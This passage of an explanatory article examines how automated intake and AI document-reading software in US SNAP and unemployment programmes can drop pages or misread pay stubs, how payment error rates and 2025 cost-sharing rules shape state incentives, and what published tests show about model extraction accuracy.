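On 1 May the agency denies the application for missing proof. That is day 30, the federal limit for a decision, which Connecticut's guidance to staff also states. On 6 May Denise gives up half a day's pay to go to the office. A caseworker opens the image, sees "page 1 of 2" and asks for the second page, which Denise has on her phone.

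| Date | Who could have caught the error | What Denise does | Extra hours | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | The agency, by comparing pages received with pages filed | Applies and uploads her stubs | 0 | None yet |
| 10–14 April | A caseworker, by opening one stub before the request went out | Reads the letter and checks what she sent | 0.5 | None yet |
| 15 April | The call-centre worker, if the job includes access to the images | Calls and sends the stubs again | 1.5 | None yet |
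| 20 April | Anyone who asked why a claimant had sent proof twice and still had none on file | Nothing, because she thinks she has complied | 0 | None yet |
| 1–5 May | A caseworker, by reviewing the denial | Reads the letter and arranges time off | 0.5 | April's $500 benefit |
| 6 May | The caseworker who finally opens the image | Goes to the office | 4.5 | $45 in wages |

Denise spends seven hours on a correction that takes the caseworker perhaps ten minutes. Her visit may also save her from having to reapply, since Connecticut, for example, has a procedure for people who complete a denied application between day 31 and day 60.

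Whether Denise loses April's $500 depends on who caused the delay. Under USDA Food and Nutrition Service guidance, a household loses its benefits for the month of application if it caused the delay and the state was not at fault. Denise's record contains a request, a ten-day deadline and no usable reply, so it would be easy to blame her. If the caseworker notes that the software dropped the pages, Denise should get the money. The agency has said it is concerned that states attribute some delays to households when the states are partly responsible, for instance because they scheduled an interview late, and a dropped page would be harder to notice.

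If the caseworker still blames her, Denise can ask for a hearing within 90 days of the notice, according to Montana DPHHS's *Requesting an Administrative Hearing/Continuation of Benefits*. The state then has 60 days to hold the hearing and decide, as Oklahoma DHS explains, or 45 days for a local hearing under the Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR § 273.15* (2025). If she asked on 6 May, she might wait until 5 July for a decision on her April food benefits.

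People who already receive SNAP have more protection. Federal regulation *7 CFR § 273.13* (2025) generally requires the state to mail them a notice at least ten days before it cuts or ends their benefits, and to explain the reason in easily understandable language. If they request a hearing within ten days of the notice, Connecticut keeps paying the old amount while they wait, as long as their benefit period hasn't ended. This doesn't help an applicant like Denise, who has no benefits to continue, and it may not help a recipient whose renewal papers went missing, because her benefit period may have run out. Continued payments also carry some risk, since Connecticut sets up a claim for repayment if the recipient withdraws her request before the hearing.

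Denise lost her claim because she missed a deadline, but the agency faced no penalty for failing to look at its own images. Claimants in *Precarious Experiences* (2024), a study of an online welfare system, described the same imbalance. One needed "a really good reason" to move an appointment, yet an agent could miss an appointment and just apologise. Another pressed the wrong button while trying to query a payment, and the system added a medical certificate to the list of things she had to supply, so she had to ask her doctor for one.

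### Three ways the burden moves

Denise's case is a repeated request, in which the agency asks for something it already has. The claimant at least learns from the letter that something is wrong. She may have the document to hand and can act before she loses any money, so until the deadline passes, the error mainly takes up her time and causes her worry.

A silent refusal or underpayment gives Denise much less information about what went wrong. Suppose the software had kept every page but read her weekly wage as a daily one. Over a five-day week, her monthly income would rise from about $1,950 to $9,750, and the agency would refuse her for earning too much. No document would be missing, so nobody would ask her for anything. If the letter says only that her income is over the limit, and she isn't sure what the limit is, she may well believe it. The software could catch this mistake by checking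 whether a home care aide is likely to earn $117,000 a year.

Smaller errors pass that kind of check. If the software drops the second page of a childcare bill and Denise's benefit is $60 a month too low, the payments arrive on time and look normal. She would have to know how the agency calculated them to notice the error, and after a year she would be $720 short. In Massachusetts, recipients can challenge the amount at any time during their certification period or whenever they discover an error, according to Mass Legal Services' *How much time do I have to ask for a fair hearing*. The rule is generous, but it only helps people who discover the error. Tina, in the Israeli study, had an obvious clue because in some months she received nothing.

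An error in the claimant's favour can later lead to a demand for repayment. If the software reads $450 as Denise's pay for a month, she looks much poorer than she is, and the agency might pay her $700 a month. Ten months later it compares her case with an employer's wage records and asks for $2,000 back. *7 CFR Part 273* has one section on restoring benefits that a household has lost and another on claims against households, so the rules provide for correcting both underpayments and overpayments. In practice, the agency can pursue an overpayment it finds, but an underpaid household may never learn that it is owed benefits.

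By then Denise has spent the money on food, and she may also have to show that she never hid her wages. In *Automated Government for Vulnerable Citizens*, Ranchordás and Scarcella argue that automated systems make accidental mistakes hard to tell from fraud. Their main example is the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud and demanded thousands of euros back. In other work, discussed on the legal scholarship review site Jotwell, Ranchordás proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that the authority has to prove the errors its automated systems detect. In Denise's case, the agency would have to produce the pages she originally uploaded before it could ask for the money back.

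### Paper offices lost documents too

One objection is that agencies were losing papers and blaming claimants long before they had AI, and much of the evidence above supports this. The Israeli interviewees dealt with faxes, letters and overworked officials, and Holler and Tarshish take the phrase "missing document syndrome" from Israeli research published in 2006. Several interviewees welcomed the agency's new website. Heli needed a whole day to get to the centre of town, and sending forms from home saved her the trip.

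Staff can treat claimants unfairly even when no software is involved. Rydén and de Andrade (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Digital Self-Service*, interviewed 24 benefit claimants in Brazil and Norway and observed the offices they visited. Staff in Brazil sometimes blamed claimants for problems with their claims, and one visitor said she felt as if she were begging for help. But the move online had also given claimants a new reason to blame themselves. Another visitor didn't know whether she had caused the problem by making a mistake in the app.

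The objection is right about the history, so none of these interview studies can show that AI intake is worse than what it replaces. Critics reply that automation changes the pattern of errors, even if it does not increase their number.

One difference is scale. *Complexity errors and administrative burdens* (2024) points out that a process with a low risk of error can still produce many errors at high volume. This alone is a weak reply, because a large paper office also makes many mistakes. It is stronger when the errors share a cause. A careless clerk loses some of the papers she handles, but a faulty software update can drop the second page of every pay stub in the state. If 50,000 such stubs arrive each month and denials go out around day 30, the fault could affect all 50,000 before the first claimant comes to an office to complain.

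Software errors are also more likely to repeat. In a paper office, it makes sense to send a document again, because a different clerk might handle it or the same clerk might do better. Software that drops a page from a file is quite likely to drop it again, perhaps at every renewal. But because these errors share a cause, the agency can search for the affected cases and reopen them all once someone identifies the fault, which nobody can do for papers that a clerk has lost. This works only if the agency keeps the original uploads and Denise's caseworker reports the problem instead of just fixing her file. Otherwise Denise has done what Rahman and colleagues call data patching, which moves her own claim forward but leaves the fault in place.

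The critics' best point is probably that these errors are invisible. A clerk at a counter might have looked through Denise's stubs and told her that a page was missing. The portal confirmed her upload before the software had finished processing it, and staff later saw a tidy record with one item outstanding. Holler and Tarshish recommend that agencies tell claimants about errors and make them easy to identify. Agencies could do this simply by showing claimants the values the software took from their documents. Denise could then have seen an empty wage box on 1 April. But this would also leave her to check the agency's work, and it would help people least if they read poorly or applied on a borrowed phone.

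## The view that payment accuracy should come first

An intake error can lead the agency to deny Denise $500 a month, underpay her by $60, or overpay her by $200 and later demand the money back. People who hold a third view of automated intake treat these as the same failure, because in each case the agency didn't pay what the law says she should get. They judge an intake system by whether the right amount reaches the right household, and care less about the hours that staff save or claimants lose.

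The view has strong support at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and among Republican leaders in Congress. The 2025 budget law has given states a financial reason to share it.

### The case for accuracy

USDA (2026) put payment errors, including both overpayments and underpayments, at 10.62 percent of SNAP benefits in fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion. The federal government has always paid for the benefits while the states decide who gets them, so a state that overpays is mostly spending federal money. Fox Business' *GOP's new landmark bill forces states to pay* reports that the Republican chairmen of the House and Senate agriculture committees want states to have "skin in the game".

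Supporters of this view also worry about public trust. Taxpayers who hear that a tenth of SNAP spending is in error may turn against the whole programme. Many will assume that the errors are fraud, although USDA (2025) said that the error rate doesn't measure fraud. People who want SNAP to survive therefore have their own reason to want accurate payments.

Accuracy protects claimants too. According to Fox 5 NY, a New York television station, a state has to recover any overpayment it finds and make up any underpayment. Denise's $2,000 debt, caused by the software's mistake, would be more than a month of her gross wages. If she were $60 short and didn't know it, she would benefit from an agency that checked its own sums without waiting for her to complain.

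### Whether effort screens out people with less need

An agency that wants to be sure of the amount usually asks for more proof, which takes claimants time. Some economists defend this hassle as a way to sort applicants. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) makes the classic argument that an agency can't observe need directly but can see who will put up with a nuisance. Suppose a renewal takes five hours. A mother with an empty fridge will complete it for $300 of groceries. A man who starts a well-paid job next month may not bother, and the agency saves the money it would have paid him without having to investigate him. Those five hours are a pure loss for everyone who completes the renewal, so the nuisance is worthwhile only if the money saved does more good elsewhere than the lost hours do harm.

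The argument fails if the effort is so much harder for needy people that they drop out first. *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute working paper, cites research by Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo, who found that the obstacles to enrolling in SNAP tend to be greater for needier people. Economists have also tested the argument on Indiana's automated welfare offices.

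Intake errors are an especially poor way to screen claimants for need. They fall on people who sent a dark photograph or a handwritten pay stub, which is little evidence that they can do without the money. The argument also depends on people knowing what they would gain from the effort, and Denise wouldn't know this if a letter had wrongly told her that she earns too much to qualify.

### How the payment error rate works

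USDA measures the accuracy of SNAP payments so that it can hold states to account. Each month, every state draws a random sample of the households that received SNAP. State auditors review each file again, re-interview the household, collect new information and work out what the benefit should have been. Together, the states review about 50,000 cases a year. USDA rechecks roughly half of these and adjusts a state's error rate if its findings differ from the state's.

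The error for a household is the gap between what it got and what it should have got, in either direction. Auditors ignore gaps up to a tolerance, which was $56 a month in fiscal 2024 and $58 in fiscal 2026. A larger gap counts in full, and if the household was ineligible, every dollar counts. The rate for the state is then:

payment error rate = sum of counted errors ÷ total benefits paid

Denise's missing $60 would count as a $60 error in 2026, but a $58 shortfall would not count. The error rate adds underpayments to overpayments. The Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million in a month (FRAC, 2026). The state pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays eligible ones by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. Its error rate is 6 percent, whereas subtracting the underpayments would give 4 percent.

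Auditors also record how each error arose. One code covers data entry errors, such as a mistyped wage, and another covers information that the household reported but the agency disregarded. These errors resemble misread and omitted fields, so the federal data already contain some record of how intake errors affect payments.

Corinth shows that an underpayment raises a state's error rate more than an overpayment of the same size, because the formula divides errors by the benefits actually paid. Suppose a household should get $300. If the state pays $400, the error is $100 out of $400, or 25 percent. If it pays $200, the error is $100 out of $200, or 50 percent. In a state with a 10 percent error rate, underpaying one household by $100 raises the rate as much as overpaying it by $122. Overpaying an eligible household by $58 or less even lowers the rate slightly, because it adds to the benefits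 paid without adding a counted error. States can't legally exploit this by setting benefits wrong on purpose, but among people who receive something, the measure slightly favours claimants. Corinth writes that it is unclear whether Congress knows about this asymmetry. The formula is older than the law that ties states' costs to it.

### What states will have to pay

States with high error rates already faced some financial penalties, but the cost-sharing in the 2025 law (H.R. 1) goes much further. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026) lists the share of its residents' benefits that a state must pay at each error rate. The last column applies these shares to the $12.6 billion that Californian households received in 2025.

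| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Yearly cost for California |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $630 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $1.26 billion |
| 10% or more | 15% | $1.89 billion |

California's rate was 10.93 percent in fiscal 2025, which would put it in the most expensive bracket. A state whose rate rose from 5.99 to 6.00 percent would go from paying nothing to paying for 5 percent of its benefits. Each state's rate is estimated from a sample, and Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) found in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* that states' bills will swing considerably from year to year by chance alone.

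Under current law, payments start on 1 October 2027. For the first year, a state can use the lower of its error rates from fiscal 2025 and 2026. After that, its share depends on its rate three years earlier. States with a rate of 13.33 percent or higher in fiscal 2025 or 2026 get a delay, so a state at 13 percent may have to pay before one at 14 percent does. The law also raised the states' share of administrative costs from about half to three-quarters in October 2026. This made careful checking by staff more expensive for states just as they needed more of it, which helps explain their interest in software.

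Congress hadn't postponed the cost-sharing as of 8 December 2026, but two proposals would delay it. A Senate committee proposed a one-year delay in October. The compromise farm bill that negotiators released on 6 December would delay it two years, until fiscal 2030, which begins in October 2029. Cameron (2026), in *Farm bill complicates efforts to avert government shutdown*, reports that opposition from some Republicans had left the bill's prospects uncertain. Turman (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, argues that a delay would let high-error states keep charging federal taxpayers for improper benefits.

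States say they need the time. In Marketplace's *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors* (2026), Elaine Waxman of the Urban Institute said that many states run SNAP on computer systems that are decades old. New tools also require federal permission and staff training. But a delay may give states less time than it seems to, because if the final law keeps the three-year lag, what states owe for fiscal 2030 will depend on their errors in fiscal 2027, which has already begun.

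### Wrongful refusals don't count

The sample for the payment error rate contains only households that received SNAP. If the agency pays Denise $440 when she should get $500, it has made a $60 error. If it wrongly refuses her and she gets nothing, that error isn't included in the payment error rate.

This is hard to reconcile with the principle behind the measure. Someone who thinks the agency should pay the right amount ought to count a wrongful denial as an underpayment of the entire benefit. People who put accuracy first can therefore answer this objection, but only by adopting a broader measure than the one Congress chose.

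Critics conclude that states can lower their error rates by turning eligible people away. Corinth replies that this is only partly true, since refusing a household also removes its correctly paid benefits from the total. If a state pays $100 million a month with $10 million in errors, its rate is 10 percent. If it then drops 10,000 households that each correctly receive $500, its rate rises to 10.5 percent ($10 million out of $95 million). A state that wants a lower rate should enrol people whose benefits it can pay correctly, some of whom are very poor.

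Now suppose that those 10,000 households have changing hours and messy paperwork, so that errors make up a fifth of what they receive. Dropping them removes $5 million of benefits and $1 million of errors, and the error rate falls to 9.5 percent. All of these households could be eligible. Corinth accepts that the formula creates greater risks for eligible people whose circumstances are hard to verify. Many of these people probably also have documents that are hard for software to read.

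It is uncertain whether states have reacted in this way. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, and by half in Arizona. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP 2026) maintains that some states have tried to cut errors partly by making it harder for eligible families to get benefits. Corinth compared three groups of states, sorted by how much they stood to gain from lowering their error rates quickly. Caseloads fell by an average of 10.3 percent where the incentive was strongest (9.0 percent without Arizona), and by 7.0 and 7.2 percent in the other two groups. The differences weren't statistically significant. This is evidence against the idea that the most threatened states cut the most, but the method can't detect a reaction that all states shared. The law also expanded work requirements during the same period, which would have reduced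 caseloads anyway.

### A separate rate for refusals

USDA does check refusals, through its case and procedural error rate. Reviewers sample cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended benefits. They ask whether the decision was accurate, the state followed procedures, the notice was clear, and everything happened on time. A case that fails on any of these points counts as an error.

The national rate was 44.5 percent in fiscal 2023, according to USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. A correct denial with a confusing letter counts as an error, so the rate doesn't mean that states wrongly refused nearly half of these households. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17 percent of cases, and some of those households may have been ineligible for another reason. Even a fraction of 17 percent would still be a lot of people. Reviewers also found fault with 17 percent of requests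 for verification, the kind of letter that Denise received when the software dropped her pages.

The rate for fiscal 2024 was slightly lower, at 43.81 percent. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) lists state figures from 7.07 percent in South Dakota to 82.30 percent in Georgia. FRAC (2026) points out that the national figure is more than four times the payment error rate. The comparison is loose because the first rate counts cases with any fault and the second counts dollars, but FRAC is right that the refusals deserve watching while states rush to reduce payment errors.

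States face few consequences when this rate is high. Under federal regulations (eCFR, *Corrective action planning*), states are to address the causes when errors reach 1 percent of refusals. After USDA broadened the measure in 2012, every state exceeded that threshold every year. A USDA memo, *New Threshold for State Submittal of CAPER Corrective Action Plans* (Ward, 2016), therefore required plans only from states above the national average. A state with an error rate of 43 percent in 2024 would not have had to file one. If every state became worse at the same pace, no additional state would have to file.

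The 2025 law does not tie cost-sharing to this rate. The regulations separately require states to fix practices that cause improper denials, which should cover software that loses pages, but someone would first have to trace the denials to the software. A state official choosing between two intake products would see that wrong payments could cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars, while wrongful denials would lead to a corrective action plan at most.

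### A simulation of AI review before payment

States under this pressure are looking for ways to catch errors before money goes out. One option is preauthorization review, in which an experienced worker checks a case after the caseworker's preliminary decision but before the household gets its benefits. Few states have enough staff to do this for every case. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated several ways to choose what reviewers look at, using federal quality control records from 48 states and the District of Columbia for fiscal 2022 to 2024.

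The first method uses a statistical model to score each household's risk of a payment error from facts such as its size, income and housing costs. Reviewers start with the riskiest cases and check chosen categories, such as earned income. The score doesn't identify where in a case an error might be, or whether there is one. Chohlas-Wood assumed that each category check takes 10 minutes and has a 50 percent chance of finding and correcting any error there.

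In the second method, a large language model reads the documents in every case file, compares them with what the caseworker entered and flags specific discrepancies. Chohlas-Wood simulated this method rather than running a model, starting from errors that auditors had already found. Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI would flag 80 percent of the detectable errors, that 80 percent of flags would be real, that checking a flag would take 5 minutes, and that reviewers would correct 80 percent of the real errors they checked. Detectable errors included a wage that a clerk had copied wrongly from a pay stub, but not income from a job the household never disclosed, which would leave no trace in the file.

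The third method combines the two. Reviewers check all the flags first, beginning with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

Twenty-seven jurisdictions started with error rates of 6 percent or higher. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6 percent, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. In the 25 that both risk scores and the combined method could bring below 6 percent, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time. AI flags alone could quickly bring California below 6 percent, but not Massachusetts, where reviewers ran out of errors that the AI could detect. Review costs were generally far below even the smallest cost-sharing bill, so a state could pay for a great deal of checking and still save money.

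These results come from assumptions, and nobody has yet tested them in a field trial. Much of the seven-fold advantage comes from the assumed speed and success rate of each check. With flags, a reviewer corrects one error for about every 8 minutes of work (5 ÷ 0.64). In ordinary review, correcting one error would take 20 minutes of work even if every category the reviewer opened contained an error, and many won't.

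Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, and the combined method stayed cheaper in most places. But its advantage varied a lot, falling to 2.8 times when ordinary checks succeeded 80 percent of the time and to 3.5 times when they took 5 minutes each. Real checks may be faster still. In a state case study cited in the paper, experienced workers checked both earned and unearned income in under 5 minutes, or about 2.5 minutes per category. At that speed the advantage could drop below two to one, although such quick checks might miss more.

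The public SNAP files leave out households that auditors found ineligible, so the simulated states start with error rates below the official ones and can reach 6 percent more easily. The files also contain only people who received SNAP. Chohlas-Wood says the study doesn't measure wrongful denials, delays or extra requests for documents. The extra requests could matter because one flag in five is false. If an agency wrote to every flagged household, 200 of every 1,000 letters would be about errors that didn't exist.

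The same kind of tool could help people like Denise. A language model run on her file before the denial went out might detect "page 1 of 2" and flag the missing page. The design allows states to use the tool on refusals, but the 2025 law gives them no direct financial reward for doing so.

### Michigan's case reader

Michigan uses AI to check SNAP cases before payment. In March 2026, David Knezek, the chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told a state senate subcommittee that the tool was helping employees go through cases line by line. Route Fifty reports that it runs on Google's Vertex AI. The department also uses character recognition to enter data from pay stubs, and a person can verify the result. Software may therefore now help both to create the record and to check it.

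*Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026) reports that the state's payment error rate rose from 9.53 percent in fiscal 2024 to 9.89 percent in fiscal 2025, and that the state could owe about $300 million a year. Another increase of 0.11 points would put Michigan in the top bracket and bring the bill closer to $450 million. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, notes that the 2025 rates mostly reflect how states worked before the new law, so they can't show whether Michigan's tool is effective.

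Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that, according to Knezek, the tool had read 17,500 cases in three months. In about 1,500 of them, it had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors, or roughly $100 per case. That is promising if the errors were real, but the total doesn't show how many of them staff confirmed or separate overpayments from underpayments. Knezek also described the tool as targeting the cases "most likely for fraud", which is a different task from finding honest mistakes. The department says eligibility staff remain responsible for all decisions.

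On 30 July 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan asked for the records behind these claims. Its letter, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), cites the state's earlier unemployment system, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The ACLU requested 13 categories of documents, including test results, contracts and staff instructions. It asked whether workers can see the tool's reasoning or only its output, and how accurate the tool is for applicants with limited English or unusual paperwork. It also asked whether Michigan got federal approval, which the ACLU says USDA requires before a state uses machine learning to assess SNAP benefits.

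The letter argues that the 2025 law encourages states to refuse people because it penalises wrongful grants but not wrongful denials. It overlooks that the error rate also counts underpayments, but it is right about denials. One of its most useful requests is for the number of reviewed applications that ended in a grant, a denial or a recalculation. Those figures would show the outcomes of cases the tool had read, though someone would still have to check whether the denials were correct. Michigan's case and procedural error rate was 49.83 percent in fiscal 2024, so its refusals already needed checking before the AI was introduced.

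## Does software make fewer errors than clerks, and whose documents does it misread?

Clerks also make mistakes, so an agency buying intake software to replace or assist them needs to know whether the software makes fewer. A fair comparison gives both the same documents. If clerks get only the pages the software rejected, they may look less accurate than they are. The test also needs a checked answer key and must count errors separately by field and direction. If a claimant earns $450 a week, recording $540 lowers her benefit and recording $405 raises it, although each is a single wrong field.

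Many published claims about document-reading software don't compare it with clerks. GSA's Public Benefits Studio suggests that software could reduce a manual error rate of 31 percent, but it takes that figure from ABBYY, a company that sells such software. The figure describes manual document flows that lead to inaccuracy, not the share of fields that clerks get wrong. The Studio also reports that its own prototype became 14 percent more accurate over three rounds of testing, but it doesn't give the accuracy at the start or the end. Wright writes that Missouri is reducing its document processing errors, but the fall in the state's payment error rate is still a projection.

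The answer key used to score software can contain errors too, because people usually write it. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) compared five automated methods with a manual transcription, entered twice by typists, of two old directories that hold about 290,000 entries on doctors. A combination of methods found about 98 percent of the entries in the typed version. Processing cost about €0.03 a page, excluding engineering, review and hardware, compared with €14.70 for typing. But nobody knows how accurate the typed version was, and the comparison can't reveal an entry that both the typists and the software skipped. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) reports that, in a test on one page of an 1887 guide, a human annotator accidentally left every field of an entry blank.

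Munim and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison, although their documents were Bangladeshi land records. Four operators each worked on 30 index pages, typing half from scratch and checking the model's drafts of the other half. Of the 60 typed pages, 56 were entirely correct, compared with 59 of the 60 checked drafts, and checking was three times faster. The model alone got 86.8 percent of index pages right, so it was probably less accurate than the typists. With a checker, it did at least as well as the typists, though the three-page difference could easily be due to chance.

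The gap was much wider on longer records. Only 14 of 60 typed versions matched the reference, compared with 37 of 60 checked drafts. A page counted only if a long passage of names and addresses matched exactly, and the reference was an earlier transcription. The model had learned from transcriptions of the same kind, so its drafts may have followed their spelling conventions more closely than a new typist would.

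### Two decades of unemployment insurance audits

The longest record of agency errors comes from US unemployment insurance. Every week, each state draws a random sample of claims, rechecks every step and records who caused any error. When the federal government began random audits in 1987, they covered only payments, so nobody knew how many eligible people the states were refusing, as Vroman explains in *The Incidence and Cost of Wrongfully Denied Unemployment Benefits*. A pilot in five states sampled refusals in 1997 and 1998, and states now audit both payments and refusals.

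Clerks probably don't cause most of the errors that auditors find. *IT Can Be Done* (Bullock and Greer, 2017) found payment errors in 25.73 percent of 193,132 audited claims from 2002 to 2011, with nearly four overpayments for every underpayment. *Complexity errors and administrative burdens*, by Matthew Young and three colleagues, found that the state agency was at least partly responsible for an error in 7.34 percent of audited claims from 2002 to 2018. The samples differ, but the results suggest that claimants, employers and others cause most errors, for example when someone keeps claiming after starting a new job. In 2025, states overpaid 12.65 percent of benefits and underpaid 0.50 percent, according to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*. Reading documents more accurately could prevent only some of these overpayments and underpayments.

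Young and colleagues tested whether automation reduces the agency's share of the errors. They had 850 observations, one for each state and year, with an average of 874 audited claims in each. They scored the complexity of a state's programme by counting how many of five rules it had, such as a waiting period or a larger benefit for people with dependants. Each additional rule went with about 5 percent more agency errors. Each additional 100 claims filed electronically went with about 3 percent more, or 1.9 errors in an average audit. (The article's text puts this at 4.5 errors, but in its table that figure belongs to a different variable.)

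Electronic filing made no measurable difference to the error rate in states with simple rules, but in states with complex rules, the rate was about 2.5 times as high where electronic filing was common as where it was not. The filing software may have misapplied complicated law, or states that spent more on software may have had fewer or less experienced staff. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right or prove that electronic filing caused the errors.

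The same four researchers reached a more favourable result with individual claims in *Administrative Errors and Race* (Compton, Young and colleagues, 2023), which used logistic regression on data from 53 programmes over the same years. Non-white claimants were more likely than white claimants to be underpaid because of an agency error. Compared with face-to-face contact with an official, automated contact reduced the chance of an agency error for every group, but some gaps between groups remained.

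Bullock and Greer looked at specific tools that the Department of Labor began funding after 2011. Their summary of a 2018 study covers state data from 2004 to 2013, adjusted for factors such as the unemployment rate and administrative spending. States that checked claimants against directories of newly hired workers had lower rates of improper payment afterwards, and so did states that improved their messages to claimants and employers. A system for asking employers why a worker had left had no detectable effect. The summary doesn't include the size of the reductions. The national error rate fell to 9.3 percent in 2013 and later rose gradually to 11.7 percent.

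Wenger and Wilkins (2009) found that claiming by telephone improved outcomes for women. Young and colleagues cite this as evidence of fewer errors, but a better outcome for the claimant doesn't necessarily mean an error was avoided.

These findings can all be true because they measure different things. Checking lists of new hires catches people who have gone back to work, so it can reduce overpayments even while the agency's own mistakes increase. Of the two studies by the same team, one compares claims handled in different ways, and the other compares whole states as electronic filing spreads.

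An invented example shows how both results can hold. A state takes 20 percent of its claims online and the rest in person. Errors occur in 6 percent of online claims and 8 percent of in-person claims, or 7.6 percent overall. The state then raises the online share to 80 percent and cuts its staff. The error rate rises to 8 percent for online claims and 14 percent for in-person claims, which are now mostly the difficult ones. Online claims are still less likely to contain an error than in-person claims, but the overall rate has risen to 9.2 percent.

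This automation consisted of web forms, telephone systems and database checks, none of which read documents, and the newest data are from 2018. Young and colleagues appear to have counted telephone claims as electronic, since the internet and telephone shares they report (46.6 and 38 percent) add up to their 85 percent average for electronic filing. Their results are weak evidence of how well a current model reads a pay stub, but they give agencies a reason to test intake software under their own rules and to track errors across the whole office as well as in the claims the software handles.

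### How well current models read

Tests from 2026 show that accuracy depends heavily on the document. Munim and colleagues tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on their handwritten Bengali records, giving it two solved pages as examples. It scored 79 percent on the fields of index pages, while their own locally trained model, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, scored 95 percent. Claude got 49 record numbers wrong on 200 pages, and in 37 of those it misread only one digit.

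Payslips are closer to the work of a benefit office. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used real scans from customers of OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The best set-up got 189 of 195 payslip fields right, and the worst got 156. Across payslips and long financial reports together, the best system got 87 percent of fields right, but only 71 percent when the researchers skipped steps such as straightening and cleaning the scans. Accuracy fell to 55 percent when they also skipped the other preparatory steps and sent in every page instead of only the relevant ones. Picking out the right pages helped most with complex financial statements and documents that weren't in English.

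*Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of the insurer John Hancock, tested AI models on 36-field insurance forms and artificial images of cheques. On the insurance forms, GPT-4.1 got about 93 percent of the text fields right but only 48 percent of the checkboxes, roughly the same as a coin toss. Benefit applications are full of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone in the household is disabled. On the cheques, the commercial models had the most trouble with dates, and pay stubs also carry several dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to return every date-like string on a cheque, which produced 686 wrong dates and 304 right ones.

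| Documents | System | Correct | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten Bengali index pages | Claude Opus 5.5, with two examples | 79% of fields | Munim and colleagues |
| Handwritten Bengali index pages | Small model trained on local pages | 95% of fields | Munim and colleagues |
| Scanned payslips | Worst and best set-ups | 80% and 97% of fields | Han and colleagues |
| Insurance forms, text | GPT-4.1 | 93% of fields | Patel and colleagues |
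| Insurance forms, checkboxes | GPT-4.1 | 48% of fields | Patel and colleagues |
| Artificial cheques | GPT-4.1 | 45% of cheques, all four fields | Patel and colleagues |
| Artificial cheques | Small model trained on similar cheques | 89% of cheques, all four fields | Patel and colleagues |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the tests scored different fields in different ways. The score for the Bengali pages, for example, includes partial credit for an incomplete list of plot numbers. GPT-4.1 is also well over a year old, and newer models may handle checkboxes much better.

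Small models did very well on the kind of document they were trained on, but they can do much worse when the layout changes. One of Patel and colleagues' trained models scored 0.983 out of 1 on familiar cheques but 0.593 on 400 Indian-style cheques with a different layout. Every cheque in its training data was dated 2024, and it returned the same date, 06/05/2024, for all 400 of the Indian-style cheques. An agency that trains a model on this year's forms would have to test it again whenever the forms change.

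There is less evidence on phone photographs. GSA's Public Benefits Studio tested some but published no separate error rate for them. He et al. used simulated blur and damage, which may not match the flaws in a photo of a pay stub taken on a kitchen table at night.

### Garbled text and plausible values

When older software fails, the result is often obvious. *Lighthouse* (2026) describes 19,504 documents from the papers of John Henry McCray, a civil rights journalist, which researchers transcribed with ABBYY's software in 2018. Many were handwritten, and some transcripts contained so little recognisable language that the project could filter them out. A benefit agency could use a similar check to send unreadable pages to a person.

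Newer models usually return correctly formatted output, even when it contains errors. In the cheque test, every commercial model produced correctly formatted output for all 750 cheques, so a program that checked only the format would have accepted them all. Yet even GPT-4.1, the commercial model that most often got all four fields right, made at least one mistake on 55 percent of the cheques.

Bad images explain only some of these mistakes. Gardella and colleagues found that when models replaced one name or word with another, the original was usually easy to read. Some models also corrected the typists' spelling, but inconsistently, and one tended to turn unclear Spanish words into English ones. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) found that models reading text in photographs of everyday scenes recognised real words accurately but failed on meaningless strings that looked like words. A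 case number has no meaning to help the model, and an unusual surname may be hard for the same reason, although the study didn't test either.

Suppose the software reads Denise's $450 as "$4S0". The rules engine can't calculate a benefit from an amount with a letter in it, so it stops, and somebody opens the pay stub. If the software reads the amount as $480 instead, the engine calculates her benefit as usual. The completeness check finds nothing missing, and $480 is an ordinary weekly wage for a home care aide. Nothing in the record gives anyone a reason to compare the figure with the stub, which is how they would find the mistake.

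Older software isn't necessarily safer for claimants, because a field it leaves blank can lead to a procedural denial. Newer software errs more like a clerk who types $540 for $450, entering a wrong value that looks plausible. Agencies may need to recheck the entries it flags and also a sample of those that look correct, as they would with a new employee's work.

### Who sends the hard documents

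No benefit agency appears to have published how often its intake software misreads documents from different groups of claimants. Researchers have measured how accuracy varies between documents and, separately, how agency errors vary between groups of people, but the link between the two is mostly inference.

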